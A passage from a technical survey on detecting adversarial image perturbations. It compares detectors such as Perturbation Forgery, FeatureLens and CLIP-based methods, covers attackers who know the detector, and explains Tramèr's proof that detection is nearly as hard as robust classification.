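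None of the detectors had trained on the generative attacks, but the design of Perturbation Forgery uses prior knowledge of them. It restricts the noise to edges because generative attacks concentrate their changes there. Without this restriction, the AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.724 on TTP and from 0.922 to 0.523 on Diff-Attack, but it stayed nearly the same on CDA, which spreads its changes more evenly. A future attack that puts its changes somewhere else might be much harder to detect.

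On CIFAR-10, detectors built from the noise of various attacks all had AUCs above 0.99 on the other attacks, so the choice of starting attack mattered little. The method's performance drops when it has fewer than 500 perturbed images for its estimates. It also had an AUC of 0.9999 on stickers, glasses and masks designed to fool face recognition, but detecting these visible objects is a different problem from detecting faint perturbations.

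The artificial noise reflects the average statistics of many perturbations, including any directions they share, and the mask ties its position to the photograph. But the procedure does not aim the noise at the class boundary nearest to a particular image, so a detector that learns from it and still recognises real attacks is unlikely to depend on the direction to that boundary. The detector has more likely learned fine-grained texture that is common to many attacks, which also explains how it can transfer between attacks that perturb the same image differently. If ordinary camera noise has a similar texture, it might cause false alarms. The main experiments do not test this because they compare attacked images only with clean ones.

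*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) transfers well between attacks using even simpler information. It reduces each image to 51 numbers. Of these, 39 describe the strength and direction of local brightness changes, nine the image's frequencies, two its edges and texture, and one its distance from a set of normal images. A small standard classifier then separates clean images from attacked ones without access to the attacked network. The tests covered the fast method, projected gradient descent, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Accuracy was 97.8 to 99.75% when the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, and 86.2 to 99.6% when it was trained on one and tested on another. Much of the transfer between these attacks therefore comes from a common image-level signal, though the lowest accuracy fell by more than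 ten points when the attack changed.

### What counts as unseen

*NeuroTrace* (2026) distinguishes between detecting attacks seen in training and detecting unseen ones, a distinction many papers blur. It trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each separately, but does not call the result "attack-agnostic" because the detector has seen every attack. For a stricter test, it trains only on white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, and tests on black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs. It then swaps the two and repeats the test.

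Attacks that are missing from a detector's training set may still closely resemble the attacks in it. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trains a detector on one of eight attacks and tests it on all eight. After training on the fast method, the detector averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. Seven of the eight attacks are the fast method or variants of it that add random starts, more steps, momentum or image transformations. The eight do not include DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the 99.8% is not evidence against the 2017 finding that a detector trained on the fast method failed on $\ell_2$ DeepFool. The eighth attack, TIPIM, was designed for face recognition. Detectors trained on two of the variants did somewhat worse on it, with an F1 score (which combines hit rate and precision) of about 94%.

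*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) sets a harder task by training its detector on the fast method and projected gradient descent, then testing it on four other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. Accuracy on ResNet18 was 97.5% for Carlini-Wagner and 93.5 to 95.5% for the other three. The best rival scored between 89.5 and 94.5% and beat the new detector by a point on one attack, although the paper describes its own method as consistently better. If the test sets were half clean, the published figures imply that the new detector flagged between 5 and 11% of clean images, which is far too many where attacks are rare.

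The same paper also reports results for the detector when it was trained on attacks against ResNet18 and tested on attacks against another network, FourierNet. It scored 87 to 95% on three attacks, while the best rival detector fell to between 73.5 and 77%. A familiar attack can therefore still be hard to detect when it targets a different classifier.

An unseen attack can be easier to detect if its perturbations are larger. In the threshold example, even a badly placed threshold scores well when the shifts along a shared direction are larger. The 2017 ImageNet transfer tests used a size of 2 out of 255 for the iterative $\ell_\infty$ attack, Perturbation Forgery used 4, and the two studies of vision-language models below used about 8 to 10. Comparing detectors from different years by their transfer scores alone is therefore misleading.

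### Detectors based on vision-language models

Some recent detectors use CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a common space, where a picture lies close to its description. Krakover and colleagues use it to measure how similar an image is to each of ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They use 200 clean images to find the main direction in which the ten similarities vary, and score an image by its position along that direction. The final detector is not trained on attacked images and does not need access to the classifier.

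On Tiny ImageNet, with three of the four attacked classifiers, the detector's AUC was 0.95 or higher for the fast method, the iterative method, projected gradient descent and AutoAttack (a standard combination of attacks), but only 0.77 to 0.86 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. With the fourth classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the AUC for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool was about 0.63.

Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the texture of the perturbations. They compared the edges in each perturbation with the edges in the photograph for 200 images. The edges matched more closely for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, while perturbations from the other attacks looked more like plain noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. A detector that has learned to recognise noise would miss perturbations that follow the picture's outlines. This could also help explain why the fast-method detector of 2017 failed on $\ell_2$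 DeepFool, and why restricting artificial noise to edges helped Perturbation Forgery detect generative attacks.

The detector's design depends partly on attacks, because the researchers used attacked validation images to choose its phrases and to decide how to combine the ten similarities. The choice of phrase made a big difference. "A noisy image" was useless for every attack, although it means almost the same as a phrase that worked. For one of the four classifiers, the published validation scores are identical to the test scores, which suggests that the same images may have been used for both.

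In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) detect attacks on the vision-language model itself. They compare each image with a large set of general phrases and summarise the similarities in 43 numbers. These numbers describe, for example, how the similarities are spread over seven groups of phrases, how far they are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network trained on projected gradient descent attacks then labels the image as clean or attacked.

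Across three image datasets and three versions of the model, detectors had AUCs of 0.901 to 0.998 on four attacks they were not trained on. Detectors tested on the same attack they were trained on had AUCs of 0.910 to 0.9995. In one case, training on projected gradient descent gave a slightly higher AUC on AutoAttack than training on AutoAttack itself (0.922 against 0.910).

The four attacks differ in how new they are to the detector. One adds momentum to the iterative method. On Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack ran in a fallback mode of 20 small steps, which makes it very similar to projected gradient descent. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a more demanding test, although it was set to continue past the decision boundary, which may make it easier to detect. The flow attack is the most demanding because it bends the image slightly instead of adding noise. The AUC for this attack was 0.90 to 0.97,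 so the detector must respond to something besides added noise.

However, a detector may not need to learn what perturbations look like. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a baseline that uses only the model's confidence in its answer. On STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, this baseline did poorly on most attacks, with AUCs as low as 0.58 for Carlini-Wagner. But for one version of the model on Tiny ImageNet, it scored at least 0.994 on all four attacks and beat the transferred detector on each. In that case, the attacks all affect the model's confidence enough to be detected from it alone, whether or not their perturbations are similar.

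## What happens when the attacker takes the detector into account

Nearly all the attacks described so far targeted only the classifier. An informed attacker also knows the detector and looks for a perturbation that fools the classifier without triggering the detector. Whether such a perturbation exists depends on a stronger kind of regularity than the experiments on those earlier attacks measured.

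### Regular choices and regular possibilities

Let $F_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of all perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ that make the classifier mislabel image $x$. An attack picks one of them, $A(x)$. The detector experiments support a claim about these picks, namely that for most images

$$\text{the detector flags } x + A(x)$$

To stop an informed attacker, a defender needs a much stronger claim, that for most images

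$$\text{the detector flags } x + r \text{ for every } r \in F_\varepsilon(x)$$

The first claim is that the perturbations an attack chooses are regular, and the second is that every perturbation in $F_\varepsilon(x)$ is regular. A fixed attack produces only one of these perturbations per image, so even a detectability of 99% doesn't establish the second claim. Metzen and colleagues made only the first claim.

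Theoretical definitions of a defence can cover all attackers of a given kind, not just known attacks. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) requires a defence to meet three conditions: its classifier must have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ (not a perturbation size here), it must let batches of ordinary inputs pass, and for every attacker with limited computing power it must either raise an alarm or misclassify at most a share $7\varepsilon$ of the batch. Tests against known attacks can show that a defence fails the last condition, but can't prove that it meets it.

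The tilted boundary from the geometric argument shows that the stronger claim can hold. In that example, the data has a standard deviation of 1 along a wide direction and 0.001 along a thin one, and the shortest perturbation that takes a typical point across the boundary has length 0.156. Suppose a detector flags every point more than three standard deviations out along the thin direction. An undetected perturbation must then move the point 0.98 along the wide direction to cross the boundary, which makes it about six times as long as the shortest one. With any size limit below 0.98, every perturbation that fools the classifier also sets off the detector.

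This calculation assumes a detector with an exact description of where the data lie. A real detector is usually a neural network that has learned an approximation from examples, so it makes mistakes, and an informed attacker can look for images that both the detector and the classifier get wrong.

### The informed attack of 2017

Metzen and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 against attacks that took it into account, with perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 1 out of 255. The attacks differed in how much weight they gave to fooling the detector. Some reduced the accuracy of a detector trained only on ordinary attacks to close to chance, while keeping the classifier's accuracy below 30%. They scored the detector only on perturbations that had fooled the classifier, because an attack aimed only at evading the detector can leave the image unchanged.

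They then trained a new detector against informed attacks from the start, recomputing the perturbations against the current detector in every batch. Training was stable, although the detector could have kept forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. With the new detector, detectability was above 70% for every version of the attack.

That is much better than chance, but the detector still misses many attacks. For example, a balanced accuracy of 70% with a false-alarm rate of 5% means that it catches 45% of the successful attacks.

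Metzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. The images that fool both networks are a subset of those that fool the classifier, and training against informed attacks may shrink this subset. The training may also scatter the remaining images, making them harder for gradient-based attacks to find. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the subset has shrunk, the detector is safer against any attacker. If the images are only harder to find, a better search could find them, and the 70% would partly reflect the weakness of the attack.

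It also covered only one dataset and used the same single family of attacks for training and testing. The size limit also matters. Every perturbation allowed under a limit of 1 is also allowed under a limit of 4, so raising the limit can only give an informed attacker more options.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten published detectors and found that many of them missed attacks even when the attacker did not know about the detector. It concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

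### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage of detection over robust classification is at most a factor of two in the size of the perturbation, if computing time is unlimited. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, while a robust classifier has to recover the right label.

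Let $g$ be a classifier and detector combined, which outputs either a class or the rejection symbol $\bot$. The system is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$g(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad g(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \leq \varepsilon$$

where $d$ measures the distance between images. The system must therefore accept the clean image and label it correctly. It may reject any altered version, but if it accepts one, it has to give it the right label. (Without the condition on the clean image, a system that rejected everything would count as robust.)

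From $g$, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier $h$ that never rejects anything. Given a possibly perturbed image $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

- If $g$ accepts $\hat{x}$, then $h$ outputs the label from $g$.
- If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, then $h$ searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $g$ accepts, and outputs the label of that image.
- If no such image exists, $h$ outputs a random label.

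Suppose $g$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If $g$ accepts $\hat{x}$, it must assign the label $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find an input that $g$ accepts, because the original image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $g$ accepts it.

The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first. But the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

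$$d(x,x') \;\leq\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\leq\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

So $x'$ also lies within the region where $g$ never accepts a wrong label. Its label must therefore be $y$, and $h$ answers correctly whichever $x'$ the search finds. This holds for every image on which $g$ is robust, so $h$ is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ on at least as large a share of images as $g$ is at $\varepsilon$. On clean images, $h$ is also at least as accurate as $g$.

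A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the original image is at 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 8. If the attacker moves the image to 4, a search with radius 4 covers 0 to 8, which includes the original and stays inside the guaranteed region. If the attacker moves it to 5, the search needs radius 5 to reach the original, so it also covers points between 8 and 10, where $g$ may accept a wrong label.

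The same argument explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Valid messages must differ enough that that many errors can't turn one into another, so a message with half as many errors is still closest to the original.

### What the proof assumes

The triangle inequality holds for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ sizes. Tramèr points out that it fails for the usual measure of adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels that the patch covers, so the proof does not extend to them. More importantly, the proof requires $g$ to be robust to every possible perturbation within $\varepsilon$. It therefore implies nothing about $h$ when a detector has only been shown to recognise the perturbations that an attack chooses.

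The proof also doesn't account for the computation the search requires. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are $9^{3072}$ pictures to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A practical search would have to skip nearly all of them and might miss the accepted ones. If $g$ is as robust as claimed, though, any image the search finds has the right label, so the search can fail only by finding nothing.

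Tramèr argues that the result matters despite the computation it requires. The construction takes a finished detector and needs no further training data, and the evidence suggests that data limit robust classification more than computing power does. For one synthetic task, researchers have proved that a robust classifier needs more data however much computation it uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks already withstand attacks on all their training images but fail on new ones. More computation does help on some artificial problems, so the argument is plausible but not proven.

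Conversely, a classifier $h$ that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be used to build a detector for perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input if $h$ gives a different label to any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$, the midpoint between $x$ and the perturbed image is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. Since $h$ is robust, it labels the midpoint correctly. The detector accepts the perturbed image only if $h$ gives it the same label as the midpoint, so any perturbed image it accepts is labelled correctly.

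Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs the midpoint to exist. The proof holds for continuous pixel values, but it fails if images can contain only whole pixel values and $\varepsilon$ is 1, because nothing then lies halfway between two neighbouring images. The resulting detector also rejects clean images close to a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as that of $h$ under attack.

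Because of the equivalence, other results about robust classifiers also apply to detectors. For some tasks, theorists have proved that any classifier must lose accuracy on clean images to become robust, so the same is true of detectors at twice the distance. Results about computing time do not carry over, because the construction itself takes so much computation. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses Tramèr's result to prove that a learner can become robust with fewer training examples if it can both reject inputs and has access to the unlabelled test inputs before answering.

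### What large claims imply

The reduction gives a quick check on any claim of robust detection. One takes the claimed accuracy at $\varepsilon$ and asks whether anyone has a classifier that does as well at $\varepsilon/2$. Many papers report only hit rates and false-alarm rates, so Tramèr used a cautious lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\geq\; 1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{classifier's error rate})$$

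He applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than the best existing one. The table shows six of the claims, with $\ell_2$ sizes for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Images and size limit of the detection claim | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, $\ell_2$ size 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
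| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ size 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ size 20/255 (Mahalanobis detector) | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ size 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ size 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The claim about handwritten digits can't be right. A perturbation of size 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could replace one with the other. The other claims are possible, but any above the best classifier's figure would amount to a breakthrough in robust classification, which the papers never mention.

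Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of worst-case performance. That is fair to papers that call their detectors robust, but not to papers that claim only to recognise certain attacks. The main results of 2017 are of the second kind.

The same bound suggests that a high detection rate against one attack doesn't extend to all perturbations of the same size. Liu and colleagues' detector, which used the larger set of steganalysis features, caught 97.9% of fast-method perturbations of size 2 on ImageNet, with 2.4% false alarms. VGG-16 labels about 72% of clean photographs correctly, so if the detector caught the same share of all perturbations of that size, there would have to be a classifier with about 67% accuracy against perturbations of size 1. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 55%. It would be very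 surprising if statistics about neighbouring pixels, computed without reference to the classifier, closed that gap.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, closely fit the factor of two. The best certified classifier Tramèr found for CIFAR-10 was correct on 39% of images at perturbation size 4, and a certified detector was correct on 37% at size 8. The figures were 33% for a classifier at size 8 and 32% for a detector at size 16. Weak attacks can't have inflated these numbers, because a proof covers every perturbation within the size limit.

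### A perfect score after retraining

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained detectors on CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16 out of 255. The detectors were nearly perfect against an ordinary attack, with an AUC of 1.00. Against informed attacks the AUC was 0.00 in most cases, which means the detectors scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Retraining the detectors on informed attacks raised their average AUC to at least 0.98 on all three datasets.

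VGG-16 classified 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. When the detector flagged 5% of clean images, the informed attacks almost never succeeded. By Tramèr's bound, this gives a robust accuracy of at least 89% at perturbation size 16, which implies an equally accurate classifier at size 8. The best classifier in his comparison had 79% robust accuracy at size 4 and 59% at size 10.

Another result suggests that the attacks had not found the worst case. The informed attacks generally became less successful as the limit on perturbation size rose. A higher limit can't hurt a worst-case attacker, because every perturbation that worked under the lower limit is still allowed. So at higher limits, the attacks must have missed perturbations that they had found at lower ones.

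Lapid and colleagues also observed that an informed attack stalled after a few steps against the retrained detectors, and took this as a sign of resilience. The stalling could equally mean, as Metzen and colleagues described in 2017, that perturbations able to evade the detectors still exist but have become hard to find by following gradients.

### Defences tested under full knowledge in 2025 and 2026

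More recent results are more modest and more credible. Rojas gave an attacker full knowledge of four detectors and a generous limit, allowing each pixel value to change by up to a tenth of the brightness range. Rojas set the detectors to flag 10% of clean images. The new detector in the thesis uses several small networks trained only on clean images to reproduce the features of a larger network. If they reproduce those features poorly, the image is probably unusual.

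On handwritten digits, the attack failed against all four detectors. On house numbers, it got past the new detector about 20% of the time and the other three almost always. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it had a very high success rate against every detector. This pattern is plausible given the reduction, since robust classifiers for handwritten digits already exist. Rojas suggests that the new detector did better on house numbers because it also responds to changes in the image itself. The Mahalanobis detector and one of the others check only the classifier's features, and an attack can keep those looking normal. The thesis acknowledges that a longer search might have succeeded more often.

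In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true labels of images altered by informed attacks. In use, the system raises an alarm if the verifier assigns a low probability to the classifier's answer. The table shows the results when the attacker knew everything about the verifier and it flagged about 5% of clean images.

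| Images | AUC, $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255 | Successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks accepted | Successful $\ell_2$ attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57% | 96% |
| House numbers | 0.81 | 56–57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51% | 38% |

Four older detectors, each facing an attack designed for it, accepted 97 to 100% of successful attacks on these datasets. Nearly all of the verifier's advantage over them comes from training against informed attacks. Without that training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.82 to 0.01. Making the training attacks imitate the internal activity of their target class, the paper's other idea, improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made it slightly worse at detection.

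The verifier still missed more than half of the $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Its balanced accuracy against them was 67 to 71%, about what Metzen and colleagues achieved in 2017, although with perturbations eight times as large. The verifier had trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so it unsurprisingly did badly against $\ell_2$ attacks on two of the three collections.

These results pass Tramèr's check easily. On CIFAR-10 they imply a robust accuracy of around 30% at size 8, and classifiers with 79% at size 4 already exist. The 30% may be an overestimate, because each attack had to produce one particular wrong label, and an attacker who accepts any wrong label has more options. The design also illustrates the equivalence, because the verifier detects attacks by classifying perturbed images correctly, which makes it a robust classifier. It is less accurate on clean images, as robust classifiers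 usually are, with 86% on CIFAR-10 compared with 93% for the network it checks.

Another approach looks at many images together. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of recent inputs $Y$ with a reference set of clean images $X$. They compute a statistic $T(X,Y)$ that measures how much the two sets differ, then shuffle the images between the sets many times to find out how large $T$ gets by chance. This gives a threshold $t_\alpha$ with

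$$\Pr\big(T(X,Y) > t_\alpha \mid Y \text{ is clean}\big) \leq \alpha$$

so the defender can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. Older tests of this type mostly compare the average features of the two sets and need large batches. One of them caught 91% of attacked batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues instead measure how widely the features spread and how much they change when random noise is added to the images. At a perturbation size of 4, their test caught practically every attacked batch of ten.

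They report that the test also withstands an attack designed with the detector in mind. Tramèr's reduction can't directly check this claim, because it applies to systems that judge one input at a time. The test can't identify which images in the batch are perturbed, and its power depends on how many of them are. Because it tests for any difference from the reference set, it may also raise an alarm when harmless circumstances change the images.

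### Attackers who cannot see the detector

An attacker with full knowledge is the hardest to defend against, but not every attacker has it. Metzen and colleagues point out that a system usually has to show its classifier's answers to users, and so to attackers, but can keep its detector's output hidden. This is the most favourable situation for a detector that relies on the regularity of an attack's choices, because the attacker cannot check which choices would look irregular.

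*Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested such a detector on particle-physics data. Without it, attacks computed mostly on other copies of a classifier fooled the classifier about 70% of the time. Adding the detector, which the attacks did not take into account, reduced this to between 5 and 8%, a lower rate than adversarial training achieved. These rates do not include clean events that the detector rejects.

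Attackers who reuse published tools without adapting them are in a similar position, since a defender can run the same tools to produce training examples. The detector only has to recognize the perturbations these tools tend to produce. It may even detect perturbations from a tool it wasn't trained on, as the detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* did after training on one attack, though such transfer is often inconsistent.

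An alarm is also useful without a corrected label if the system has a safe fallback. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system could ask a person to verify someone's identity, or that a partly autonomous machine could hand over control. But an attacker who can see this reaction knows whether the detector fired. By trying many images, the attacker can learn something about the detector even if it stays hidden.
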